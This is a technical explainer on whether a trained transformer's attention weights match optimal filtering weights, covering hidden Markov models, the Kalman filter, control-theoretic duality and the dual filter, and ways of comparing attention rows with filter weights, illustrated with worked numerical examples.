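# Do a trained transformer's attention weights match optimal filtering weights?

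## What is an optimal filter, and what are attention weights?

An optimal filter estimates the current state of a changing system from noisy observations, with the lowest possible expected error. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or other symbols) and computes probabilities for the next one. Its attention mechanism takes weighted averages over the tokens so far, using weights called attention weights. An optimal filter's estimate can often be written as a weighted sum of the observations so far. Researchers can therefore train a transformer on data for which they know the optimal filter and check whether the two sets of weights agree.

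### Estimating a hidden state

A filter estimates a hidden state, an unobserved variable that changes over time and generates the observations. In satellite navigation, the hidden state includes the receiver's position and velocity, and the observations are the arrival times of satellite signals, each with a small error. In *Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing*, Särkkä and Svensson (2023) classify estimation tasks by the time of the state being estimated. Filtering estimates the receiver's current position from all the signals so far. Prediction estimates a later state or, for a language model, the next observation. Smoothing re-estimates a past position using signals that arrived afterwards. A transformer predicting the next token has access to only the tokens so far, so the comparison concerns filtering and prediction.

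The simplest setting that has all the necessary parts is the hidden Markov model (HMM). Its hidden state has finitely many possible values and changes with fixed probabilities that depend only on its present value. An HMM is defined by the starting probability μ(x) of each state x, the transition probability A(x, x′) of moving from x to x′, and the emission probability C(x, z) that state x produces observation z. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use Jason Eisner's example in *Speech and Language Processing*. A climatologist in the far future wants to know which days of a past summer were hot, but has only a diary of how many ice creams its author ate each day. The first day is hot with probability 0.8. After that, a day is hot with probability 0.6 if the previous day was hot and 0.5 if it was cold. The author eats one, two or three ice creams with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 on hot days, and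 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 on cold days.

Even with all these numbers, the climatologist must still infer the hidden state from the observations. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a source that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, over and over. Someone who knows the pattern must still work out from the digits where the sequence is in the cycle. The result is the belief state, the probability distribution over hidden states given the observations so far.

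The forward recursion computes the belief state one observation at a time. It moves the old belief through the transition probabilities, multiplies the result for each state by the probability that this state would emit what was just observed, and rescales so that the total is one. With b for the belief state and z for the observation,

$$b_t(x') = \frac{C(x', z_t)\,\sum_x b_{t-1}(x)\,A(x,x')}{\sum_y C(y, z_t)\,\sum_x b_{t-1}(x)\,A(x,y)}.$$

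At the first step the starting probabilities μ take the place of the sum over x.

Suppose the diary begins with a three. Hot scores 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and cold 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so after rescaling the belief in "hot" is 0.94. The next entry is a one. Before reading it, the climatologist moves the belief forward: 0.94 × 0.6 + 0.06 × 0.5 gives a probability of 0.59 that the second day is hot. A one is more typical of cold days, and multiplying by 0.2 for hot and 0.5 for cold, then rescaling, brings the belief in "hot" down to 0.37. Prediction needs one more transition. The third day is hot with probability 0.54, and averaging the emission probabilities accordingly gives 0.34, 0.40 and 0.26 for one, two and three ice creams. (Smoothing would return to the first day, where the second entry lowers the probability of heat very slightly, from 0.941 to 0.936.)

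With two kinds of weather, there are 2ᵀ possible histories of T days. The recursion accounts for all of them, but the computation it needs grows only in proportion to T.

Authors differ in how they time observations relative to states, which changes the details of the recursion but not its logic. In Jurafsky and Martin's version, a day's state emits that day's observation. Chang and Mehta (2025), in *Dual Filter*, let the state at time t emit the observation at t + 1, so the next-token probability is the average of C(x, z) over the belief state, with no transition in between. Shai and colleagues attach the emission to the transition from one state to the next.

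The Kalman filter is the counterpart of the forward recursion for hidden states made up of continuous quantities, such as position and velocity. It applies if the state evolves linearly, the observations depend linearly on the state, and all the noise is Gaussian. The belief state is then exactly Gaussian, so a mean and a covariance matrix describe it completely. At each step, the filter projects the mean forward, uses it to predict the observation, and corrects the mean by the difference between the actual and predicted observations times a gain. The gain is larger when the observation is reliable relative to the projection. Rudolf Kalman published the filter in 1960. The older Wiener filter is a limiting case of it and, as Särkkä and Svensson note, works only for signals whose statistics stay the same over time.

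### What "optimal" means

The word refers to expected error under a stated model. If the aim is to estimate a number and the penalty is the squared error, the best estimate is the conditional mean, the average of the unknown quantity given the observations. That is the quantity the Kalman filter computes. For tokens the target is the whole conditional distribution of the next one, and the usual penalty is the cross-entropy loss. Chen, Chang and Mehta (2025), in *Differentiable Filtering for Learning Hidden Markov Models*, train an HMM-based network with this loss, exactly as developers train language models:

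$$\ell = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t(z_t),$$

where pₜ(zₜ) is the probability that the predictor gave, in advance, to the token that then appeared. Before the second diary entry the climatologist's probability for "one" was 0.32, so that entry costs −log 0.32, or about 1.13 with natural logarithms.

The loss has a floor, and a short calculation locates it. Let p be the true conditional distribution of the next token and q the distribution a predictor announces. The expected loss is

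$$-\sum_z p(z)\log q(z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z) + \sum_z p(z)\log\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}.$$

The last sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and equals zero only when q and p are the same. The term before it, the entropy of p, does not depend on the predictor. The lowest possible loss is therefore the average of that entropy over histories, called the conditional entropy, and a predictor reaches it only by outputting the filter's probabilities.

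A near-minimal loss is useful evidence that a predictor has learned to filter only when naive guessing does much worse. For the third day of the diary, the minimum expected loss is the entropy, about 1.084, while giving each count a probability of one third has an expected loss of 1.099. On a source like this one, a loss within 0.02 of the minimum would be almost no evidence that a predictor had learned to filter.

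### Inside a transformer layer

A decoder-only transformer, the design behind GPT-style language models, outputs next-token probabilities at every position, using only the tokens up to that position. It first replaces each token with its embedding, a learned vector of d numbers. In the original design it then adds a second vector that encodes the position. From there on every position has its own running vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its results. Write σₜ for this vector at position t, as it enters a layer. (Machine-learning papers often call such vectors "hidden states" too, a usage that has nothing to do with the hidden state of an HMM.)

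An attention head multiplies σₜ by one learned matrix to get a query vector qₜ, and multiplies the vector σₛ at each position s up to t by another learned matrix to get a key vector kₛ. The inner product of query and key is a score for how strongly position t should draw on position s. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, turns them into the attention weights:

$$\alpha_{t,s} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t^{\top}k_s/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{r=1}^{t}\exp\left(q_t^{\top}k_r/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}, \qquad s \le t.$$

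Here dₖ is the dimension of the key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with that dimension. The sum stops at t because the causal mask hides all later positions. For example, scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights are always positive and sum to one, which will matter later because filter weights can be negative.

The weights settle how much each position contributes, and the value vectors settle what it contributes. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, write the head's output as

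$$c_t = \sum_{s \le t}\alpha_{t,s}\,v_s, \qquad v_s = W_O W_V\,\sigma_s,$$

where W_V and W_O are two more learned matrices. The second of them, the output map, carries the result back into the coordinates of the residual stream, so vₛ is what position s actually adds there per unit of attention weight.

A layer usually has several heads, each with its own matrices and therefore its own attention weights. The layer adds all the heads' outputs to σₜ. The term "residual path" is common because this addition keeps the old vector and adds a correction to it. A feed-forward network, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), then applies a nonlinear function to the vector at each position separately and adds the result to that vector. After the last layer, a final matrix and a softmax over the vocabulary convert each position's vector into next-token probabilities.

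Attention is the only one of these steps that moves information between positions, and it ignores their order. Chang and Mehta point out that shuffling the earlier inputs to an attention layer, while keeping the current one in place, leaves the output at the current position unchanged. A filter has to take order into account. After the diary entries 3, 1, 2, the forward recursion gives a probability of 0.54 that the third day was hot, and after 1, 3, 2 it gives 0.58, because more recent evidence counts for more. A single attention layer without position information would return the same answer for both. Some transformers supply that information by adding a term to each score that depends only on the lag, the number of steps back, instead of adding a position vector to the embedding.

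### One running summary or a look back at everything

The forward recursion stores only the current belief state. Once it has updated on the second diary entry, it can discard both entries, because the belief state contains everything in the past that is relevant to the future. Recurrent neural networks also store one vector and update it at each step. A transformer keeps a vector for every position, and attention at position t reads all t of them in one operation. The work per token therefore grows with the length of the sequence, whereas a filter for an HMM does the same amount at every step. However, a transformer can process all positions of a training sequence in parallel.

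Piotrowski and colleagues see a tension between Bayesian updating, which is recursive, and attention, which is not. Each Bayesian update multiplies and rescales the belief left by the previous one, so the effect of an early observation depends on everything that came after it. In a transformer's first layer, a value vector depends only on its own token and position. One layer of attention therefore can't run the recursion step by step and has to reach the same prediction, or one close to it, in a different way.

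One such route is to predict from a window of recent observations. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports this for a small transformer trained on HMM data. After the attention layer, a linear readout could recover the recent tokens from the model's internal vector, and the learned map from that vector to the prediction nearly matched the theoretically best linear map from the last eight observations. Using such a window loses little accuracy when old observations quickly become uninformative, as with the ice-cream weather, and more when they stay informative. A transformer that doesn't run the recursion can still represent the belief state. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a three-state HMM and found that a linear map from its 64-number residual stream closely recovered the belief states, including their fractal arrangement.

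### Why the data are synthetic

Nobody has the optimal filter for ordinary text. *What can we learn from signals and systems in a transformer?* (Chang and Mehta, 2025) lists the language model GPT-2 with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context of 1,024. The number of possible full-length contexts has more than 4,800 digits, so almost none of them recurs, and counting what follows each one can't give the next token's probabilities. Researchers can compare two language models' losses on text, but they don't know how far either is from the lowest possible loss.

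When experimenters generate data from an HMM they specified themselves, they can use the forward recursion to compute the exact next-token probabilities for any history. The conditional entropy is the lowest expected cross-entropy loss any predictor can achieve on that data. Kudre, Chang and Mehta (2026), in *Transformer-like Inference from Optimal Control*, use this minimum as the benchmark when they compare attention weights with filter weights. In small cases, experimenters can check every possible history. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) uses sequences of ten observations from a three-state source with three symbols, so there are only 19,683 possible histories of length nine.

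The filter in such an experiment has an advantage because it is given the correct μ, A and C, while the transformer must learn whatever it needs from samples. For sources with unknown parameters, *Learning Source Structure* (2026) uses a fairer standard, a Bayesian predictor that is given the source's family and infers the rest from the sequence. Across six kinds of source, two-layer transformers came close to this predictor when the shared structure was visible in the tokens. When it was hidden, more layers and longer training closed most of the gap.

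Training can also fail to produce optimal predictions. In *Dual Filter*, Chang and Mehta trained nanoGPT, a small open-source transformer, on data from several HMMs. It predicted about as well as the filter when only a few tokens were likely to come next, but comparatively poorly on other HMMs, including one with 384 hidden states and 66 possible tokens. When a model predicts poorly, a mismatch between its attention weights and the filter weights might only reflect the poor prediction, and the experimenter can tell only if the source of the data is known.

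## How can an optimal filter be written as weights on past observations?

The Kalman filter updates a mean and a covariance at each step, so its formulas don't explicitly include weights on past observations. Substituting each update into the next gives these weights. For an HMM, this simple substitution fails because the forward recursion rescales after every multiplication, and the weights have to depend on the data.

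### Unrolling the Kalman filter

Consider a random walk. A hidden number x takes a Gaussian step of variance 1 at each time, and a sensor reports x plus independent Gaussian noise, also of variance 1. With gain K, the filter updates its estimate on each new measurement z as follows:

$$\hat x_t = \hat x_{t-1} + K\,(z_t - \hat x_{t-1}) = K z_t + (1-K)\,\hat x_{t-1}.$$

The gain soon settles at a constant. Let p be the error variance just before a measurement arrives. The gain is then p/(p + 1), the measurement reduces the error variance to p/(p + 1), and the next step of the walk adds 1. For p to stay the same from step to step, p = p/(p + 1) + 1, which simplifies to p² = p + 1. The positive solution is the golden ratio, 1.618, and the gain is 0.618. (*Lainiotis filter, golden section and Fibonacci sequence* derives golden-section coefficients for a random walk with a related algorithm.)

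Replacing the previous estimate by its own update, and the one before that by its update, gives

$$\hat x_t = K\sum_{j\ge 0}(1-K)^j z_{t-j} = 0.618\,z_t + 0.236\,z_{t-1} + 0.090\,z_{t-2} + 0.034\,z_{t-3} + \dots$$

The weights are positive and sum to one, and the latest five measurements hold 99% of the total. After a finite number of measurements, the small remaining weight goes to the starting estimate. A noisier sensor spreads the weights over more measurements. With measurement variance 4, the weights on the latest three measurements, newest first, are 0.390, 0.238 and 0.145.

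Attention weights are also positive and sum to one, but the optimal weights here have these properties because the state follows a random walk, not because they are optimal. Suppose instead that the next x is −0.9 times the present one plus noise, so the state tends to change sign at each step. The optimal weights then begin 0.597, −0.216, 0.078 and sum to only 0.44.

Econometricians have long wanted such weights to see which past data most influence an estimate. *Computing Observation Weights for Signal Extraction and Filtering* (Harvey and Koopman, 2000) gives algorithms that compute them for any linear state-space model, including models whose matrices change over time. *wex* (Ginker, 2026) provides software that computes them for the Kalman filter and smoother.

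### Finding the weights by optimal control

Kudre and colleagues solve for the weights directly, with optimal control, the branch of mathematics that looks for the cheapest way to steer a system. A short case shows what estimation has to do with steering. Keep the random walk, but let x₀ produce the measurement z₁ and x₁ produce z₂, and estimate x₂. The starting value x₀ has mean μ₀ and variance 1. Put weight w₁ on z₁, w₂ on z₂ and the remainder on μ₀, and call the resulting estimate S. Its error is

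$$x_2 - S = (1-w_1-w_2)(x_0-\mu_0) + (1-w_2)B_1 + B_2 - w_1W_1 - w_2W_2,$$

where B₁ and B₂ are the steps of the walk and W₁ and W₂ are the measurement errors.

The first three coefficients, from latest to earliest, are y₂ = 1, y₁ = 1 − w₂ and y₀ = 1 − w₁ − w₂. All five noise terms are independent with variance 1, so the expected squared error is y₀² + y₁² + y₂² + w₁² + w₂². Choosing the weights therefore means steering y backward in time from 1 toward zero, where both nonzero values of y and nonzero weights add to the error. With both weights at zero, the error is 3. The weights that minimize it are w₂ = 0.6 and w₁ = 0.2, which bring y down to 0.4 and then 0.2 and give an error of 1.6. The Kalman filter gives the same weights and the same error variance. A third measurement changes the weights to 0.615, 0.231 and 0.077, latest first, which are already close to the steady-state values.

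This correspondence between the lowest estimation error and the lowest control cost is called duality. Kudre and colleagues apply it to a general linear Gaussian model, in which the hidden state X is a vector and may depend on up to τ of its own earlier values:

$$X_{t+1}=\sum_{s=1}^{\min(\tau,t+1)}A_{t+1,s}X_{t+1-s}+B_{t+1},\qquad Z_{t+1}=CX_t+W_{t+1}.$$

The matrices A govern how the state evolves and C how it affects the observations. The covariance matrices of B, W and X₀ are Q, R and Σ₀. To estimate the combination fᵀX_T of the state's components at time T, the optimal weight on observation Z_{t+1} is −u_t, where u solves

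$$y_t=\sum_{s=1}^{\min(\tau,T-t)}A_{t+s,s}^{\top}y_{t+s}+C^{\top}u_t,\qquad y_T=f,$$

$$\eta_t=\sum_{s=1}^{\min(\tau,t)}A_{t,s}\,\eta_{t-s}+Qy_t,\qquad \eta_0=\Sigma_0y_0,$$

$$u_t=-R^{-1}C\eta_t.$$

The first line runs backward from the target and the second runs forward from the start. The vector ηₜ, which the paper calls the momentum, is the covariance between the hidden state at time t and the final estimation error. The last line is then the familiar condition from regression that the final error must be uncorrelated with every observation. If the error were correlated with an observation, a small change in that observation's weight would reduce the error.

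Each pass of these equations turns one sequence of T vectors η into another, and the solution is a sequence that a pass leaves unchanged. When the state depends on its entire past, Kudre and colleagues put the computation for a state with d components at order T²d², compared with T³d² for a Kalman filter that has to keep estimates of the whole history. The T²d² figure covers one pass, so the advantage depends on how many passes are needed. Simply repeating the pass may not converge. In the random-walk example with a single observation, a guess of 0 for the weight gives 1, and 1 gives 0 again. Averaging the two gives the correct weight of 0.5.

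### Weights that depend on the data

In the linear Gaussian model, the weights don't depend on the values of the measurements. Fixed weights like these are rarely enough for an HMM. Two binary observations have four possible histories, so the estimate may need four different values, but a constant and two fixed weights provide only three adjustable numbers. Letting the weight on the second observation depend on the first adds a fourth.

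Kudre and colleagues use this idea to represent the filter's estimate for any number of observations:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(X_T)\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_T\right]=\text{constant}-\sum_{t=1}^{T}U_{t-1}^{\top}\,e(Z_t).$$

Here f can be any function of the hidden state. If f is 1 on hot days and 0 on cold ones, the left side is the probability that the day is hot. If f(x) = C(x, z), the left side is the probability that the next token is z. The function e turns a token into numbers, and for binary observations e(1) = +1 and e(0) = −1. Each U_{t−1} may depend only on observations before Zₜ. The minus sign is a convention from control theory, so the weight in the ordinary sense is −U_{t−1}.

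The proof for binary data takes one step and repeats it. Hold the first T − 1 observations fixed, and write S⁺ for the estimate if the last observation is 1 and S⁻ for the estimate if it is 0. Then

$$S=\tfrac12\,(S^{+}+S^{-})+\tfrac12\,(S^{+}-S^{-})\,e(Z_T).$$

Setting e(Z_T) to +1 gives S⁺, and setting it to −1 gives S⁻. The weight on the last observation is (S⁺ − S⁻)/2, which depends only on earlier observations. The average, (S⁺ + S⁻)/2, also depends only on earlier observations, so applying the same step to it gives the weight on Z_{T−1}, and so on until only a constant remains. At each step two equations determine two unknowns, so the weights are unique.

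The argument is the same for a larger vocabulary. *Duality Theory for Filter Stability in Hidden Markov Models* (Mehta, 2026) presents it for m + 1 tokens, where each weight is a vector of m numbers. The codes of m tokens are the m unit vectors, and the code of the remaining token is minus their sum. The average counts every token equally, whatever its probability.

Any function of the sequence has such an expansion, even the output of a bad predictor, because the proof doesn't use the HMM or the fact that S is a good estimate. The existence of the weighted sum therefore doesn't show how a predictor works. The expansion also doesn't compress the filter, since the weight on the tenth observation can take 2⁹ = 512 different values, one for each history before it.

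A small example makes the weights concrete. The hidden state is 1 or 0, keeps its value with probability 0.9 at each step, and emits its own value with probability 0.8. It starts at 1 with probability 0.8 and emits each observation before it moves. The forward recursion gives the probability that the state is 1 after two observations:

| Z₁ | Z₂ | Probability that X₂ = 1 | As a weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
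| 1 | 1 | 0.867 | 0.610 + 0.110 + 0.147 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.573 | 0.610 + 0.110 − 0.147 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.740 | 0.610 − 0.110 + 0.240 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.260 | 0.610 − 0.110 − 0.240 |

If Z₁ = 1, the two possible answers are 0.867 and 0.573. Half their difference is 0.147, the weight on Z₂, and their average is 0.720. If Z₁ = 0, the weight on Z₂ is 0.240 and the average is 0.500. Half the difference between the two averages is 0.110, the weight on Z₁, and the average of the two is 0.610, the constant.

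The second observation changes the belief more after a 0 because a 0 contradicts the prior. The 0 lowers the probability that the state is 1 to exactly 0.5, where new evidence has the most effect. After a 1, that probability is 0.853, and another observation changes it less.

The weights are unique only if every observation sequence has positive probability. The filter's estimate is undefined after an impossible history, so any value can be used there, and different values give different weights. For example, if a source always alternates between 0 and 1, then e(Z₁) + e(Z₂) is always zero, so adding 5 to both weights changes no prediction. Chang and Mehta give a sufficient condition for uniqueness, which is that every hidden state emits every token with positive probability. The source that Kudre and colleagues use for their comparison with nanoGPT doesn't meet this condition, because each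 of its hidden states emits only one token.

### The control problem for an HMM

Averages and half-differences define the weights, but computing them that way requires the filter's answer for every possible history. The control formulation replaces this with a rule for each step. As in the linear case, a quantity runs backward from the target, but now it is a function Yₜ(x) of the hidden state, starting from Y_T = f. For binary observations, in the form Mehta gives,

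$$Y_t(x)=\sum_{z}C(x,z)\sum_{x'}A(x,x')\,Y^{z}_{t+1}(x')+c(x)\,U_t,\qquad c(x)=C(x,1)-C(x,0),$$

where the superscript z marks the value Y_{t+1} would have if the next observation were z. Yₜ(x) is what remains to be estimated at time t if the state is x: the expected value of f(X_T), less what the weighted later observations will contribute.

For any choice of U, take μ(Y₀), the average of Y₀ over the starting probabilities, as the constant. Mehta then splits the estimation error into a part due to the unknown starting state and one further part for each step. The part for each step collects the surprise in the transition and the surprise in the emission, and has mean zero given everything before it. The parts are therefore uncorrelated and their variances add:

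$$\mathbb{E}\left|f(X_T)-S_T\right|^2=\operatorname{var}\left(Y_0(X_0)\right)+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\left(N_{t+1}^2\right),$$

where N_{t+1} is the part for step t + 1. The right side is a control cost, and the U that minimizes it yields the conditional mean. The first term measures how much the unknown starting state still matters at the end, and Mehta uses it to prove when a filter forgets a wrong prior.

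*Arrow of Time in Estimation and Control* (2024) treats Kalman's linear duality as a special case of a more general duality for HMMs, which Chang and Mehta adapted to discrete time and discrete tokens. According to Mehta, Todorov had earlier concluded that Kalman's duality does not extend beyond linear Gaussian models.

The optimal control is a feedback law: it depends on the current Y and the current belief state. For binary observations it reduces to a regression coefficient,

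$$U_t=-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\left(Y_{t+1}(X_{t+1}),\,e(Z_{t+1})\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_t\right)}{\operatorname{Var}\left(e(Z_{t+1})\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_t\right)}.$$

In the example, after Z₁ = 1, the covariance between the final state and the code of Z₂ is 0.120 and the variance of the code is 0.821. Their ratio is the weight of 0.147. The Kalman gain is also a covariance divided by a variance. (For larger vocabularies, the main text of *Dual Filter* prints one term of the formula with a minus sign. The derivation and pseudocode in its appendices have the correct plus sign.)

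Chang and Mehta also work out how much a wrong weight costs. With binary observations, using U instead of the optimal weight at step t adds the average of

$$4\,p_t(1)\,p_t(0)\,\left(U_t-U_t^{\text{opt}}\right)^2$$

to the expected squared error, where pₜ is the predicted distribution of the next observation. The factor in front is 1 when the observation is a coin flip and about 0.04 when one outcome has probability 0.99. A predictor can therefore give badly wrong weights to predictable tokens and lose almost no accuracy.

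### The dual filter

There is an obvious circularity here. The feedback law needs the belief state at every time, and the belief state is what the weighted sum was supposed to deliver. Chang and Mehta treat this as a fixed-point problem. Along the optimal solution, with bₛ for the belief state at time s,

$$\sum_x b_s(x)\,Y_s(x)=\mu(Y_0)-\sum_{t=1}^{s}U_{t-1}^{\top}e(Z_t),\qquad 1\le s\le T.$$

Belief states determine the weights, and the weights determine belief states. The correct sequence of beliefs is one that this loop returns unchanged.

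The partial sums on the right differ from the filter's earlier predictions. In the example with Z₁ = 1, the sum after one observation is 0.610 + 0.110 = 0.720, while the probability at that point is 0.853 that X₁ = 1 and 0.782 that X₂ = 1. The sum estimates Y₁, the part of the final answer that does not come from the second observation. Predicting at a different time requires a new set of weights, much as attention computes a new set at every position.

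The dual filter algorithm searches for the fixed point. Given one observed sequence, it starts with a rough belief at each position, proportional to the probability C(x, zₜ) that state x would emit the token there. It then runs backward from the target, computing the weights from the current beliefs, and sums those weights forward to get new beliefs.

Like a transformer layer, one such pass takes T vectors of d numbers, one per position, and returns T vectors of the same size. Both combine information from different positions, but later tokens don't affect earlier positions. The crude starting beliefs correspond to token embeddings, and averaging C over the final beliefs corresponds to applying the transformer's last matrix.

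The dual filter resembles a transformer less closely inside the pass. It repeats one fixed map, while each transformer layer has its own learned matrices. It also gets the order of the observations from the transition matrix A, whereas a transformer gets it from position information. Chang and Mehta find no counterpart to A in a transformer. They set out to derive an architecture of a similar shape from the prediction problem alone, and they say they aren't modelling a transformer.

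Applying the feedback law directly is impractical for language because the computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. The dual filter avoids this by treating each position as having two possible outcomes, the token that appeared or any other token. It then needs only the column of C for the token that appeared, and a pass takes on the order of d²T operations regardless of vocabulary size.

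If the beliefs at every position up to t are correct, the next pass gets position t + 1 right. Chang and Mehta use this in a "single-shot" version that computes the beliefs in order, with one backward pass for each of the T positions. It takes on the order of d²T² operations in total, the same order that Kudre and colleagues give for a transformer layer. The forward recursion computes all the belief states in an HMM with only order d²T operations, so the dual filter's advantage is that it produces the weights, not that it is faster.

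However, the binary shortcut can change the weights. When the algorithm computes the weight on Z₁, it uses the later weights from the given sequence, even for the case where Z₁ takes its other value. In the example with Z₁ = 0, it gives a weight of 0.090 and a constant of 0.590, while the full representation gives a weight of 0.110 and a constant of 0.610. Both predict 0.500, since 0.590 − 0.090 = 0.610 − 0.110 = 0.500.

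Chang and Mehta computed control weights over 256 steps for HMMs with 384 hidden states. They varied how slowly the hidden state's dependence on its past decays, as measured by the size of the transition matrix's second-largest eigenvalue.

At 0.3, only the latest few observations had noticeable weight, and the weights were nearly identical across ten sampled sequences, so the filter behaved almost like a linear one. At 0.9, the weights extended much further back and varied more between sequences. At 1, where the state moves around a fixed cycle, the earliest observations carried all the weight because about six of them were enough to determine the position in the cycle. Optimal weights therefore don't always decrease with lag, and attention concentrated on distant tokens may be optimal for the source.

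### Different codings and targets give different weights

The weights depend on how the tokens are coded. If we code them as 1 and 0 instead of +1 and −1, a 0 adds nothing whatever its weight, so the constant must be the prediction for the history 0, 0, which is 0.260. The weight on Z₁ is then the effect of changing it from 0 to 1 while Z₂ = 0, which is 0.573 − 0.260 = 0.313. Given Z₁ = 1, the weight on Z₂ is 0.867 − 0.573 = 0.293. The predictor is the same, but the first observation now has the larger weight, whereas the second did under the +1/−1 coding (0.147 against 0.110).

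Part of the change comes from scale. The codes are now one unit apart instead of two, which doubles every weight, turning 0.147 into 0.293 but 0.110 into only 0.220. The rest comes from the baseline, because the weight on Z₁ is now the effect of Z₁ when Z₂ is 0 instead of its average effect over both values of Z₂.

A third convention credits each observation with the amount by which it revised the forecast of the final state. Before any data, the probability that X₂ = 1 is 0.692. Observing Z₁ = 1 raises it to 0.782, and Z₂ = 1 raises it to 0.867. For the history 1, 1, the three conventions divide the same answer as follows:

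| Convention | Constant | Contribution of Z₁ | Contribution of Z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes +1 and −1 | 0.610 | 0.110 | 0.147 |
| Codes 1 and 0 | 0.260 | 0.313 | 0.293 |
| Forecast revisions | 0.692 | 0.090 | 0.085 |

Each row adds up to 0.867, apart from rounding. Which observation the optimal filter weights more depends on the convention used to divide the belief among observations. The constrained belief updates that Piotrowski and colleagues compare with attention divide it another way, with a separate correction for each past token.

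Chang and Mehta allow other codes for larger vocabularies, as long as the codes of all but one token form a basis and the last code is the negative of their sum. Switching between codes in this family changes the weight vectors but not each observation's contribution, which is the product of weight and code. With two tokens, the family contains only rescalings of +1 and −1. The 1/0 coding is outside the family, so it could also change the contributions, although its weights are equally well defined.

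The weights also depend on what the filter estimates. In the example, the probability that the next observation is a 1 equals 0.2 plus 0.6 times the probability that the state is 1, so the weights for predicting the next observation are 0.6 times the weights for estimating the state. With three or more hidden states, the weights for two quantities may not be proportional, and each token in the vocabulary then has its own set of weights.

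The weights also depend on the scale of the target. The HMM representation adds up to a probability, whereas a transformer's last matrix produces log-probabilities, up to a constant. If the target in the example is the log-odds that the state is 1, the weights with +1/−1 coding are 0.543 on Z₁ and, on Z₂, 0.789 if Z₁ was 1 or 1.046 if Z₁ was 0. The weight on Z₂ after a 0 is 1.33 times its weight after a 1, compared with 1.64 times on the probability scale. If the hidden state never changed, every observation would have the same weight on the log-odds scale, log(0.8/0.2) = 1.386, but the weights on the probability scale would still depend on earlier observations.

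## How can attention weights be compared with filter weights?

Choosing the filter's target, the token coding and the scale determines a single set of optimal weights. An experimenter can compare these weights with several quantities from the transformer, and which observation matters most can depend on the quantity used.

### What to take from the transformer

The simplest choice is the attention row, the weights α that position t gives to itself and to earlier positions. Kudre and colleagues compare these rows with control weights. But a row on its own doesn't determine what the head adds to the residual stream:

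$$c_t=\sum_{s\le t}\alpha_{t,s}\,v_s$$

$$c_t=\sum_{s\le t}\tfrac12\,\alpha_{t,s}\,(2v_s)+\tfrac12\cdot 0$$

The second line describes a head with half the attention weight and twice the value vector at every position. The remaining half of its attention goes to an extra position whose value vector is zero. Both heads add the same vector. The factor could also differ from position to position, which would change the relative sizes of the attention weights in the row. Only the product of attention weight and value vector, the effective weight, reaches the rest of the network.

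Piotrowski and colleagues predict the attention of a one-layer transformer from theory, but their equations fix only the product of a position's attention weight and its value vector. A position that gets more attention from the next position must therefore have a proportionally shorter value vector. In their trained models, the first position got unusually high attention, and its value vector was shorter than the others.

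The effective weight is a vector, while a filter weight for a binary observation is a number, so comparing them requires turning the vector into a number. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) used the vector's length, ‖αv‖, now often called norm-weighted attention. They applied it to BERT, an early language model trained to fill in masked words. Earlier studies had found that many of BERT's heads attend strongly to the marker that separates two passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the marker's value vectors were short. The rank correlation between attention weight and value length was −0.69 for this marker and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. In a German–English translation model, they also used the largest weight to guess which German word each English word translates. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0%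 with norms.

A length is never negative, so norm-weighted attention can't show that an observation lowers the estimate. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add the direction. Their weight for position s is

$$\alpha_{t,s}\,\frac{\lVert v_s\rVert}{\lVert c_t\rVert}\,\cos(c_t,v_s),$$

which is negative when the value vector points against the head's output. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained 5.5% of the variance in these contributions. Without the first position, they explained 45%, and attention multiplied by the cosine explained 83%. Cunningham and Muça Cirone also deleted the value vectors of the tokens that each measure ranked highest. Deleting those with the largest contributions, whatever their sign, damaged predictions more than deleting those with the most attention or the largest norms.

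A made-up attention head shows how the measures differ. It attends to a start marker and two observations, and its value vectors lie along a single direction, so each can be written as one number.

| | Start marker | First observation | Latest observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Value | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Effective weight | 0 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Norm-weighted attention | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
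| Contribution weight | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

If both observations have code +1, this head computes the same sum as a filter with weights −0.2 and 0.6, but the largest entry in its attention row is on the marker. The contribution weights have the right signs but the wrong scale, because dividing by the head's output makes them sum to one.

A fixed readout direction keeps both sign and scale. Take two tokens with codes e = +1 and −1, and suppose the value vector depends only on the token. Write v̄ for the average of the two value vectors and ṽ for half their difference, so a token's value vector is v̄ + ṽe(Zₛ). Let r be the direction in the residual stream that carries the prediction. Because the attention weights sum to one,

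$$r^{\top}c_t=r^{\top}\bar v+\sum_{s\le t}\alpha_{t,s}\,(r^{\top}\tilde v)\,e(Z_s).$$

This is a constant plus a weighted sum of token codes, the same form as the filter's estimate. The product α rᵀṽ is the number to compare with the filter weight on Zₛ. The formula is exact only for a first attention layer with a linear readout. After an MLP, no single direction r works for every input, and in later layers each position's vector already mixes several observations.

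An experimenter can change one observation and record how the prediction changes, without looking inside the network. In the two-state example of the previous section, flipping Z₁ changes the filter's answer, and half that change is 0.063 if Z₂ = 1 and 0.157 if Z₂ = 0. These average to 0.110, the optimal weight on Z₁. Averaging over later tokens in the same way would give weights for any predictor, including a transformer.

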